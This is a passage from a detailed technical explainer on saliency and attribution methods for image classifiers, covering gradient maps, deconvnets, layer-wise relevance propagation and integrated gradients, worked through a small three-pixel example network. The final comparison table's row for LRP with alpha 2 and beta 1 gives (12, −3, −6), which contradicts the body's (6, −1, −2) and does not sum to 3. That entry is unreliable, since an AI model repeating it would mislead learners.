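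The fourth step discards the gradient's sign. The signed gradient shows that brightening the first pixel raises the score and brightening either of the others lowers it, but the map shows only that the first is twice as influential. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, which calls the method "vanilla gradient", suggests displaying either the absolute values or the positive and negative values separately.

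Researchers also differ over the fifth step. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, tried the largest absolute value and the 2-norm (the square root of the sum of the squares). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, added up the absolute values. The choice can change how pixels rank. Suppose one pixel has derivatives of 0.3, −0.4 and 0 for red, green and blue, and another has 0.45, 0 and 0. The second pixel ranks higher by the largest absolute value (0.45 to 0.4), but the first ranks higher by the 2-norm (0.5 to 0.45) and by the sum (0.7 to 0.45). *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) avoids the choice by drawing a separate heatmap for each colour.

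*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines sensitivity analysis using another common version, which squares each derivative. The example pixels then get scores of 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6, the squared length of the gradient. Squaring ranks individual derivatives in the same order as taking absolute values does, but it increases the contrast between them, so a map of squares looks more concentrated than a map of absolute values from the same backward pass.

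### Predicted drops and true drops

If the linear approximation held for large changes, the gradient would also give the score drop from removing a pixel. One would multiply each derivative by the amount of the change. For the example network, with 0 as the replacement, the results are:

| Pixel set to 0 | Derivative | Pixel value | Predicted score drop | True score drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
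| Second | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Third | −1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

The prediction is right for the second pixel and twice the true value for the other two. Following the first pixel down from 3 to 0 shows where the error comes from:

| First pixel | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Score of class 1 | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
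| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

The score falls by 2 for each unit of darkening until the first pixel is as dark as the second. At that point A switches off and C switches on, and since C supports class 1, further darkening raises the score again. The gradient at 3 does not reflect this rise, because C was off and the backward pass replaced its weight with 0. As the third pixel darkens, B switches off halfway through and the score levels off at 4.

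The second pixel can fall to 0 without switching any unit, so the prediction for it is exact. Accuracy therefore depends more on the size of the change than on what the change is called. Replacing each pixel with the average value, 2, changes the first pixel by 1 instead of 3 and leaves the third unchanged. No unit switches before any of these changes is complete, so the predicted drops of 2, 1 and 0 are all correct.

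In a photograph classifier with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, much smaller changes might switch some of them. Each switch changes the gradient abruptly, although the score stays continuous. For example, the images (3, 1.99, 2) and (3, 2.01, 2) have nearly the same class 1 score, 2.01 and 1.98, but their gradients are (2, −1, −1) and (2, −2, 0). Samek and colleagues argue that these jumps make gradient maps strongly local, so that they mostly highlight details that would make a given car look more or less like a car, and seldom the features that make up the whole car. Gradient maps of large networks also tend to be speckled, and researchers disagree about whether the method or the network causes this.

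### Locating objects with the map

Simonyan and colleagues tested their expectation about objects by entering the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013, a large annual image recognition challenge. Entrants had to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it, with five guesses per photograph. Their network had learned from class labels alone, without any boxes.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" used each gradient map to draw a box around the object. Pixels in the top 5% of the map provided a sample of the object's colours, and pixels in the bottom 30% a sample of the background's. A standard segmentation program, GraphCut, then used these samples to divide the whole photograph into object and background. The box enclosed the largest connected piece of the object. The paper repeated this for each of the five classes with the highest scores.

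The error rate was 46.4%. Some of these errors had nothing to do with the map, since a guess with the wrong class counted as an error wherever the box was. The winning entry, which had used box labels in training, had an error rate of 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues' own entry from the previous year, which had also used box labels but with an older technique, had an error rate of 50.0% on the same dataset. Later systems have much lower error rates than any of these.

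This is good evidence that large gradients tend to fall on or near the object. If they had been scattered at random, the two colour samples would have been much the same, and GraphCut could not have used them to separate the object from the background. The precision of the maps is harder to judge. Simonyan and colleagues used GraphCut because they thought a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, and GraphCut could extend the selected area to the rest. They didn't report how well a simple guess, such as a box in the middle of the picture, would have done with the same predicted classes.

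The result is much weaker as evidence about explanation, because the features a classifier relies on need not match the object's outline. Birchfield's cat and automobile classifier relied heavily on a white square in the corner. A faithful map of that classifier would highlight the corner and do badly in a localisation contest, where a misleading map that outlined the automobile would do well. Context can also be a legitimate reason for a classification. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where the paper's own method assigned some of the relevance to the leaf.

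Even when a classifier uses only the object, an outline of the object shows little about how the classifier uses it. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3. A heatmap that covers the whole digit locates it perfectly but doesn't show why it isn't an 8. To show that, the heatmap has to mark the gap on the left, where an 8 would have ink, even though the gap isn't part of the digit.

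### Saturation

A pixel can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues show this in the 2017 paper with a network of one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$$

As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for larger $x$. Because of this effect, which researchers call saturation, the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, even though only the input could have raised the output.

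The example network saturates too. In the image (3, 1, 0), the third pixel is darker than the second, so B is off. The score of class 1 is 4 and its gradient is (2, −2, 0). Brightening the third pixel to 2 would turn B on and lower the score to 3, so the darkness of that pixel helps class 1, even though a slight change in its brightness doesn't affect the score.

Removing one pixel at a time doesn't always solve the problem, because it can fail in the same cases as the gradient. Suppose a network computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ and both pixels are 1. The gradient is zero for both, and removing either one leaves the output at 1. The same redundancy hid the zebras' heads from Gu and Tresp.

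Sundararajan and colleagues looked for saturation in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer photograph classifier from 2014. They gradually brightened 30 random photographs from black to normal. For most, the probability of the top class levelled off by a fifth of the normal brightness. The network classified one photograph as "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the high-gradient pixels were to the left of the camera and above it. Setting those areas to zero raised the probability to 0.9966. At low brightness, however, the pixels with the largest gradients were on the camera.

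The softmax scales the whole map by the same factor, $P_c(1-P_c)$, which is about 0.006 here because the probability is 0.9938. This makes the map fainter but doesn't move its bright spots from the camera to the wall. A better explanation is that the scores before the softmax also levelled off, as did the activity in the layers inside the network. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the gradients of important features shrink late in training, once the network has learned those features well and the image is far from any boundary between classes.

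A gradient of zero correctly indicates that a slight change to the pixel would leave the score unchanged, but it doesn't show that the pixel played no part in the score. Baehrens and colleagues had already discussed a related case, in which the class probability is at a peak and every slight change lowers it. The gradient is zero there, but the second derivatives still identify which features matter, though not in which direction. On a completely flat stretch the second derivatives are zero as well, and Baehrens and colleagues concede that using them gives no meaningful explanation there.

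The other remedies compare the image with a reference. DeepLIFT, from *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference input. A later version, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), makes the same comparison and can pass information back through a unit even where its gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the path from a reference image to the actual one and multiply the average by the difference between the two images. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the gradient of $f(x)$ is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the result is 1, the full change in the output. In the network with two redundant pixels, each pixel gets 0.5. Both methods depend on the choice of reference, which again raises the question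 of what counts as a blank image.

### Adding the same function to every score

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the class score, while Baehrens and colleagues differentiated the probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that this choice has serious consequences. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every class score. The probabilities stay the same, because $e^{g(x)}$ appears in every term of the softmax and cancels:

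$$\frac{e^{S_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

The gradient of each score, however, changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything.

In the example network, let $g$ be $5x_3$. The scores for the image (3, 1, 2) go from 3 and −1 to 13 and 9. They still differ by 4, so the probability of class 1 is still 0.982. The difference between the scores is unchanged for every other image too, so the two networks agree on all labels and probabilities. But the gradient of the class 1 score changes from (2, −1, −1) to (2, −1, 4), which makes the third pixel the most important one. Score drops have the same weakness. Setting the third pixel to 0 raises the class 1 score by 1 in the original network but lowers it by 9 in the new one.

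This also works on a large network. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a modified version of VGG19, an image classifier, that produces the same probabilities as the original. The test used Grad-CAM, a related method that weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by gradients. On a picture of a football, the heatmap from the modified network's scores highlighted the upper left corner, while the heatmap from its probabilities was the same as the original network's.

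Ordinary training does not rule out such networks, even if people only build them to make this point, because the usual training error depends only on the probabilities and is the same whatever $g$ is. It is then unclear why the score gradients of ordinary networks look sensible at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that one can read a class score as the logarithm of how typical an image is of the class, up to a constant. The gradient would then point towards more typical images of the class, and it would look sensible to the extent that the network had learned what such images look like.

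Srinivas and Fleuret tested this with an 18-layer network and CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. They judged each gradient map by replacing the pixels it ranked lowest with the image's mean value and checking whether accuracy held up. When training changed how well the scores measured typicality, the maps improved or worsened along with them. Gradients from the improved networks also identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This result is the most awkward one for gradient maps, since it means they probably depend a good deal on the pictures and not only on the network being explained. The two researchers advise against using score gradients for explanation at all.

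A less drastic reply is to differentiate the difference between two scores. Whatever $g$ is, it cancels in the subtraction. The gradient of the class 2 score in the example network is (1, 2, −3), so the gradient of the difference is

$$(2,-1,-1) - (1,2,-3) = (1,-3,2)$$

After adding $5x_3$ to both scores, the calculation is (2, −1, 4) − (1, 2, 2), which again gives (1, −3, 2). With more than two classes, one can subtract an average of all the score gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret's own formula for the gradient of the training error shows that this is the gradient of the log-probability:

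$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

The reply works, but it changes the question. The first pixel ranks highest in the map of the class 1 score but lowest in the map of the difference, where the second pixel ranks highest. The third pixel changes sign, as it did between score drops and probability drops. Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores when generating images because they wanted to leave out the other classes. For a softmax classifier trained in the usual way, though, only the differences between scores have a fixed meaning, so "why this class and not that one?" is the better-defined question, although someone still has to choose the other class.

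Using the log-probability avoids that choice, but its gradient is close to zero when the network is confident (in the example, it is 0.018 times the gradient of the difference). Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training can then outweigh it. They also describe a trick that can change any gradient map, including one of a difference, by adding a very fine ripple to the output. A ripple of $0.001\sin(10000x)$, for example, changes the output by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by as much as 10. The same ripple can change a score drop by no more than 0.002, so a score drop is much harder to disturb in this way.

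## Deconvolutional networks, which project activity back to the image

Score drops and gradients both start from a classifier's output. Zeiler and Fergus designed the deconvnet to show what in a photograph makes a unit inside the network respond strongly. This is easy to see in the first layer, where the filters multiply pixels directly and can be drawn as small pictures. A filter in the fourth layer multiplies the outputs of the third, so a viewer can learn very little from a drawing of its weights. The deconvnet turns the response of such a unit back into pixels.

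### From building images to probing a classifier

The method grew out of the model that Zeiler and colleagues presented in 2010, which learned without labels to build images from feature maps. It approximated each colour channel $y_c$ of an image as a sum of convolutions,

$$y_c \approx \sum_k z_k * f_{k,c}$$

where $f_{k,c}$ is a filter and the feature map $z_k$ records where, and how strongly, to draw that filter. Many sets of feature maps give the same image, so the training procedure favoured sets with few non-zero values. After training on pictures of fruit and vegetables or of city scenes, the first layer contained edges, the second corners and curves, and the third more complex shapes such as boxes and groups of parallel lines.

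The 2010 model had no pooling. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011) added it in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*. Pooling makes it harder to rebuild the image because a pooled value does not include the position it came from. They therefore stored the position of the largest value in each pooling region, and called these stored positions switches.

They also used the switches to examine each feature map, taking its largest activation across the 3,060 training images and passing it down to the pixels with the switches from the image that produced it. The projections from the fourth layer looked like fairly complete objects. The switches mattered a good deal. Putting each value at the centre of its region instead made the reconstructions jittery, and spreading it evenly over the region blurred them. Both changes also made a standard classifier that worked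 from the reconstructions less accurate.

Zeiler (2014), in *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, explains why the work then moved to classifiers. Storing the top feature maps and all the pooling positions for millions of images would have taken too much memory, and adding a label-based training objective had not improved results. At nearly the same time, AlexNet showed how well a large convolutional classifier could perform. The switch was simple in practice because the forward computation of a convolutional network is the backward computation of a deconvolutional one, and vice versa.

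An early test of the deconvnet as a probe used a small classifier and a picture of a horse. The projection from the third layer reproduced many of the picture's edges with max pooling, but had no discernible structure with average pooling, which has no largest value to locate. Zeiler also tried a classifier that picked its pooling positions at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. Its projections still resembled the horse, but almost all of the structure disappeared when the positions were picked without regard to the activations. Much of a projection's likeness to the picture therefore comes from the pooling positions.

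### The procedure

To project an activation back to the image, Zeiler and Fergus proceed as follows:

1. Run the classifier forward on an image and store the switches at every max-pooling layer.
2. Choose one activation, meaning one position in one feature map, and set everything else in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value at the position its switch records, with zeros in the rest of the region.
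4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
5. Filter: apply the transposed filters, which gives the backward signal for the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the signal reaches the pixels, skipping step 3 where the classifier has no pooling.

For unpooling, take a 2 by 2 region with the values 1, 5, 0 and 2. On the way up, the classifier keeps the 5 and stores its position, the top right. Suppose the backward signal that later reaches this region is 3. Then the two operations are

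$$\begin{pmatrix}1&5\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\text{pool}}\;5 \qquad\qquad 3\;\xrightarrow{\text{unpool}}\;\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Unpooling is only an approximate inverse of pooling, because it could not recover the 1 and the 2 even if the signal were 5. Zeiler and Fergus's classifier used 3 by 3 pooling regions. Its first pooling layer had 96 output maps of 55 by 55 values, so that layer alone needed 290,400 switches.

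They apply a ReLU in the deconvnet because the classifier's ReLUs remove all negative values from its feature maps, and a valid reconstruction of those maps shouldn't contain negative values either. The 2011 model didn't rectify when projecting back to the image, and its feature maps could be negative.

An obvious alternative was to reuse the ReLU mask, the record of which units were active in the forward pass, and block the signal at every unit that had been off. In a footnote to the 2014 version of the paper, Zeiler and Fergus mention that they tried this and that the pictures were much less clear. This is a practical reason to prefer rectification, but a clear picture can still misrepresent what the unit responded to. They also note that the deconvolutional procedure resembles backpropagating a single activation, apart from the rectification and the omission of a step that normalises contrast.

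Unit A of the example network has an activity of 2 for the image (3, 1, 2). To project this activity back, we set those of B and C to zero. There is nothing to unpool, and rectification leaves the 2 unchanged. The transposed filter then turns the 2 into (2, −2, 0), a bright first pixel beside a dark second one. This is the pattern that A detects, scaled by A's activity. Projecting B, which has an activity of 1, gives (0, −1, 1).

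### The case for projections

Zeiler and Fergus claim that a projection shows which input pattern caused the activation. They argue that the projection uses the same filters that produced the activation, and switches from the same image, so each piece of the pattern goes back to where the classifier found it. The result looks like a small piece of the photograph, in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out most. Since the classifier learned its features to tell classes apart, the projection should also give some indication of which parts of the image distinguish one class from another.

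The alternatives in 2013 had weaknesses. One alternative was to search for an artificial image that excites a unit as much as possible. This search needs a carefully chosen starting point, and the single image it finds doesn't show how far an input can vary before the unit stops responding. Another was to collect the patches of photographs that excite the unit most. A patch contains everything in that part of the photograph, so the viewer has to guess what matters, whereas a projection picks out structure within the patch.

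Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge that a projection covers only a single activation, not the joint activity of a layer. A class score can depend on any combination of a layer's activations.

### Nine projections for each feature map

Zeiler and Fergus chose feature maps at random from layers 2 to 5. For each, they found the nine strongest activations among the 50,000 photographs of the validation set, projected each activation separately back to the image, and printed the projections beside the original patches. Using nine instead of one shows how much the input can vary and still activate the same feature map.

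Feature maps in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in the third responded to textures, including mesh patterns and printed text. Those in the fourth were more class-specific, with one map responding to dogs' faces and another to birds' legs. Those in the fifth responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in various poses. The projections also exaggerated some parts of the image, notably dogs' eyes and noses.

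For many of these maps, such as one whose nine patches all showed dogs' faces, the patches alone would have led to the same description. The projections added the most for one map in the fifth layer. Its nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections all concentrated on the grass in the background and left out the objects in front of it. This suggests that a classifier trained only to name objects had learned a feature for their surroundings.

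However, these nine photographs out of 50,000 show only what activates a feature map most strongly. The same map might respond more weakly to quite different things in many other photographs.

Zeiler and Fergus also followed feature maps through training, projecting each map's strongest activation at several stages. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training photographs. The upper layers took 40 to 50 passes, which was a good reason not to stop training early. Some projections changed abruptly between stages because a different photograph now produced the map's strongest activation.

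Researchers still make pictures of what units respond to, but often by generating new images. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) note in *VITAL* that images from traditional methods often contain artefacts or repetitive patterns. Their method guides the generation with statistics of real image features and also works on modern types of network.

### Changing the first layer

Zeiler and Fergus then used the pictures to improve a classifier. They began with a copy of AlexNet, whose first layer has filters of 11 by 11 pixels and a stride of 4, meaning that the filter moves four pixels at a time. They saw two problems:

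- **Missing frequencies:** the first-layer filters were a mixture of very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between.
- **Aliasing:** projections from the second layer contained false patterns, which appear when a network samples an image too coarsely. If a filter moves four pixels at a time, stripes narrower than that can look like broader stripes that aren't in the photograph.

Drawing the filters shows the first problem, so only the second needed a deconvnet. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 by 7 and the stride to 2. The new first layer had more distinctive features and fewer "dead" ones, and the aliasing disappeared from the second layer. They also noticed during training that a few first-layer filters dominated the rest, so they limited the size of the weights.

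The error rates on the validation photographs fell too. The third row below comes from Zeiler's thesis, and the others from the paper.

| First layer | Feature maps in layers 3, 4 and 5 | Top class wrong | Correct class not in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 by 11, stride 4 (copy of AlexNet) | 384, 384, 256 | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| 7 by 7, stride 2 | 384, 384, 256 | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| 11 by 11, stride 4 | 512, 1,024, 512 | 38.3% | 16.4% |
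| 7 by 7, stride 2 | 512, 1,024, 512 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The first two rows show an improvement of 2.1 and 1.6 percentage points, but this can't be attributed to the first layer alone. Zeiler and Fergus also changed the stride of the second layer, and they connected layers 3 to 5 fully where AlexNet had left out some connections. The thesis network in the third row did equally well with the old first layer, just by having more feature maps in the middle layers.

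Comparing the last two rows gives a better estimate of the repair's effect, because both networks have the additional connections and the larger middle layers. The difference is 0.8 and 0.4 points. This still includes the effect of changing the second layer, and some of it may be chance, because each row is a single trained network. The pictures revealed a real fault, and fixing it probably helped, but less than the headline comparison implies. All these error rates are now out of date, and the winning entry in the 2013 competition already had a top-five error of 11.7% on the test photographs.

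### Checking a projection by covering the region

Because a projection can look convincing and still be wrong, Zeiler and Fergus checked theirs by measuring how the grey square affected the strongest fifth-layer feature map. If the projection showed what excited the map, covering that region of the image should reduce the map's activity. The activity dropped sharply when the region was covered. They concluded that the projection corresponded to the structure that stimulated the map, and that this validated their other projections.

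The same check works on the example network's unit A, whose projection was (2, −2, 0). Setting the first two pixels to 0 lowers A from 2 to 0, while setting the third to 0 leaves it at 2. The negative value in the projection marks a pixel that was lowering A, and setting only that pixel to 0 raises A to 3.

This is good evidence about location, partly because covering pixels involves no backward pass and so can't share the deconvnet's errors. It is weaker evidence about detail, because the square is too coarse to test individual lines within a projection, and a plain patch from the same part of the photograph would have passed the check equally well. To test what projections add to patches, one could take the photographs that excited the grass map, cover only the grass and then only the objects in front of it, and see which lowers the activity more. The published check used only three photographs.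 The thesis adds a fourth, of an ambulance, where the strongest feature was the front wheel but the classifier's output depended on many parts of the vehicle.

### Starting from a class score

Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvnet to visualise feature maps, and covered parts of the image with a grey square to explain the output. In 2014 they distinguished their work from that of Simonyan and colleagues, who projected back from the fully connected layers rather than from convolutional features.

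Researchers later used deconvolutional networks to project class scores back to the image. Samek and colleagues made heatmaps this way in 2015 and described the method as carrying a prediction from the output down to the input. They combined the three colour values into one number per pixel, as they did for gradient maps. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) likewise published deconvnet pictures for the classes "indigo bunting" and "saxophone" in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

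This has since become the usual meaning of the term. In Captum, a software library for explaining networks, *Deconvolution* starts from whichever output the user chooses, and a separate function starts from a unit inside the network. The documentation from DEEL-AI, another such library, also describes the deconvnet as starting from the output score. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) included deconvolution among five methods for explaining a classifier of cats and dogs, and found that the heatmaps looked similar to the output of a simple edge detector.

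For class 1 of the example network, the backward signal at the hidden units is (2, −1, 1), the output weights of A, B and C. Rectifying it gives (2, 0, 1). The transposed filters then distribute these values over the pixels:

| Pixel | From A (signal 2) | From B (signal 0) | From C (signal 1) | Deconvnet map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Second | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

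The map is (1, −1, 0), while the gradient of the same score is (2, −1, −1). Rectification removed the signal for B because B counts against class 1, and B was the only unit connected to the third pixel. The map therefore assigns that pixel zero, although setting the pixel to 0 would raise the class score from 3 to 4. C keeps its signal even though C was off for this image.

The example also shows how the reason for rectifying changes when the deconvnet starts from a class score. Zeiler and Fergus wanted each layer's signal to be a valid reconstruction of the activity there. The rectified signal (2, 0, 1) has no negative values, as they required, but the actual activities were (2, 1, 0), with B on and C off. The example network also has no pooling, so it has no switches to bring in information about the image, and the class 1 map is (1, −1, 0) for every image. Samek and colleagues point out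 that the same applies to any network without pooling layers, so the deconvnet shows features typical of the class and can't explain an individual image.

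## The objection that sensitivity does not explain a decision

Samek and colleagues also had a broader objection, which applies to both gradient maps and the deconvnet. A gradient shows what changes would make a picture more or less like a car, but it does not explain what in the existing picture made the network recognise a car.

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, describe a photograph of a scooter whose gradient map has large values on the empty street, which is hardly evidence of a scooter. They say this is because putting something like a motorbike there would raise the score. This doesn't fully explain the map, because adding a motorbike is a large change and a gradient describes only very small ones. Still, a pixel can have a large derivative without containing anything that supports the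 class.

Bach, Binder and colleagues make a geometric version of the argument in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). They consider classifiers for which a positive score means that the object is present and a score of zero means maximal uncertainty. An explanation should then account for the difference between the image and a nearby one that scores zero. The gradient doesn't necessarily point towards or away from such an image. It may point towards a nearby peak in the score, where the classifier's answer is still the same.

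The objection to the deconvnet is that its values have no stated relation to the score. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the rectification, which discards negative evidence, and to the lack of normalisation between layers, which lets a few large values dominate the heatmap. In the example network, an extreme case, the deconvnet map for class 1 is (1, −1, 0) for every image. Its values add up to 0, and no formula could recover the score from a map that never changes. Zeiler and Fergus could fairly answer that they designed the deconvnet to show patterns, not to measure shares of the score. Bach and colleagues similarly describe the deconvnet as an attempt to reconstruct the image, and their own method as an attempt to reconstruct the decision.

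### Dividing up the score

What they wanted instead was a decomposition, a set of pixel relevances $R_i$ that add up to the class score:

$$\sum_i R_i = S_c(x)$$

Squared gradients don't satisfy this, since in the example they add up to 6, the squared length of the gradient, not the score of 3. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* therefore describes them as a decomposition of the function's local variation rather than its value.

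A linear classifier without a constant term is easy to decompose, because its score is a sum of terms $w_i x_i$, one for each pixel. Sensitivity analysis returns $w_i^2$ or $|w_i|$, whatever the image contains. Samek and colleagues argue in their 2016 paper that a feature should count as relevant only if the classifier reacts to it and it is present in the image. The product $w_i x_i$ takes both conditions into account.

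The obvious extension to a deep network is gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's derivative by its value. For the example network this gives

$$(2 \times 3,\; -1 \times 1,\; -1 \times 2) = (6, -1, -2)$$

and these shares do add up to 3. They do so because the network consists of ReLUs and has no biases (constants that a unit adds to its weighted sum). Halving the brightness of every pixel in such a network halves the score, and the same holds for any other positive factor. Most real networks have biases, and the shares then miss the score by whatever the biases contribute.

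Shares of a score are convenient because one can add them up over a region. Samek and colleagues compared the relevance inside and outside the boxes around objects in the 20 classes of a standard dataset. Most of the relevance was inside the box for aeroplanes and sheep, while a much larger share was outside it for chairs and sofas.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues proposed a more general method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the pixels. The central requirement is a conservation rule, which says that the total must be the same in every layer:

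$$S_c(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k = \sum_j R_j = \dots = \sum_i R_i$$

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* compares this to an electrical circuit, where the current that flows into each junction also flows out.

Conservation alone isn't enough. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that conserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so that nothing can ever count against it. They therefore divide relevance according to what each unit contributed in the forward pass. If unit $j$ has activity $a_j$ and a weight $w_{jk}$ to unit $k$ above it, the basic formula is

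$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{h} a_{h} w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

For class 1 of the example network, the calculation goes like this:

1. The score is 3. Unit A contributed 2 × 2 = 4, B contributed −1 × 1 = −1 and C contributed 0, so their relevances are 4, −1 and 0.
2. A's activity of 2 came from 3 for the first pixel and −1 for the second. A's relevance of 4 therefore splits into 4 × 3/2 = 6 and 4 × (−1)/2 = −2.
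3. B's activity of 1 came from 2 for the third pixel and −1 for the second. B's relevance of −1 splits into −2 for the third pixel and 1 for the second.
4. The second pixel's total is −2 + 1 = −1.

The result is (6, −1, −2), exactly the same as gradient times input.

When a unit's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the formula's denominator is close to zero and the shares can become enormous. One remedy is to add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator's absolute value, but this absorbs some of the relevance. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the example gives (3, −0.625, −0.75), which adds up to only 1.625.

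Another remedy handles positive and negative contributions separately. It multiplies the positive shares by $\alpha$ and the negative ones by $-\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$ to preserve the total. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only positive contributions count, and the example gives (3, 0, 0). With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, it gives (6, −1, −2). Both add up to 3.

### When LRP is just gradient times input

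The agreement in the example is not a coincidence. *Not Just a Black Box* proves it by following relevance through two layers at a time. If each denominator includes the unit's bias, it equals the activity of an active unit, and the same activity appears in the numerator of the step above, so the two cancel. For the path from the score through A to the first pixel,

$$3 \times \frac{2 \times 2}{3} \times \frac{3 \times 1}{2} = 3 \times 1 \times 2 = 6$$

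where the right-hand side is the pixel's value times the two weights along the path. Only the pixel's value and the gradient are left.

The equivalence holds for the basic formula with a negligible $\varepsilon$ if ReLUs are the only non-linear units, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) confirm in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. With other activation functions, LRP replaces the slope of the function $f$ at a unit's input $z$ with the ratio $f(z)/z$. For the hyperbolic tangent at $z = 2$, the slope is only 0.07 but the ratio is 0.48, so LRP passes much more relevance through a saturated unit. The sigmoid is 0.5 at $z = 0$, so its ratio becomes huge near zero. At $z = 0.01$, the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful heatmaps for networks with sigmoids,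 and they suspect these large ratios are the reason.

LRP also works where there is no gradient to multiply. Bach and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished polygons from circles using features that changed in jumps. The heatmap was positive near polygons and weakly negative near circles.

In ReLU networks, the basic version of LRP gives the same result as gradient times input, so it also jumps abruptly where the gradient does. For the nearly identical images (3, 1.99, 2) and (3, 2.01, 2), the shares are (6, −1.99, −2) and (6, −4.02, 0). The positive-only version gives (2.01, 0, 0) and (1.98, 0, 0), which is much more stable but leaves out all evidence against the class. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) describes a compromise that multiplies the positive weights by $1 + \gamma$. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives gradient times input, while larger values give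 more robust heatmaps that tend to be closer to Shapley values. With $\gamma = 1$, the example gives (4.11, −0.54, −0.57), which is closer to the Shapley values of (4.5, 0, −1.5).

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the path averages that dealt with saturation, also decompose the difference between two images' scores. With $x'$ as the reference image, or baseline, pixel $i$ gets

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

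Sundararajan and colleagues prove that these shares add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property they call completeness. They recommend a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image, because the shares then add up to roughly $S_c(x)$. In practice, the average takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

Gradient times input still fails under saturation, because it is zero wherever the gradient is zero. In Sundararajan and colleagues' own example, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, the basic formula of LRP assigns nothing to $x$ and the whole output of 1 to the bias, although they say LRP avoids the problem.

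Another criticism of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is that two networks that compute the same function can receive different heatmaps if their internal steps differ. This can't happen where LRP equals gradient times input, so the criticism applies only to its other versions.

Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, also involves choices. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), it assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley value divides the output equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The researchers concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

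The example network has the same difficulty. The methods below all explain the same class 1 score of 3:

| Method | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Deconvnet | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score drop, with 0 as the replacement | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| LRP, basic formula | 6 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
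| LRP, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| LRP, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 12 | −3 | −6 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0, 0) | 6 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
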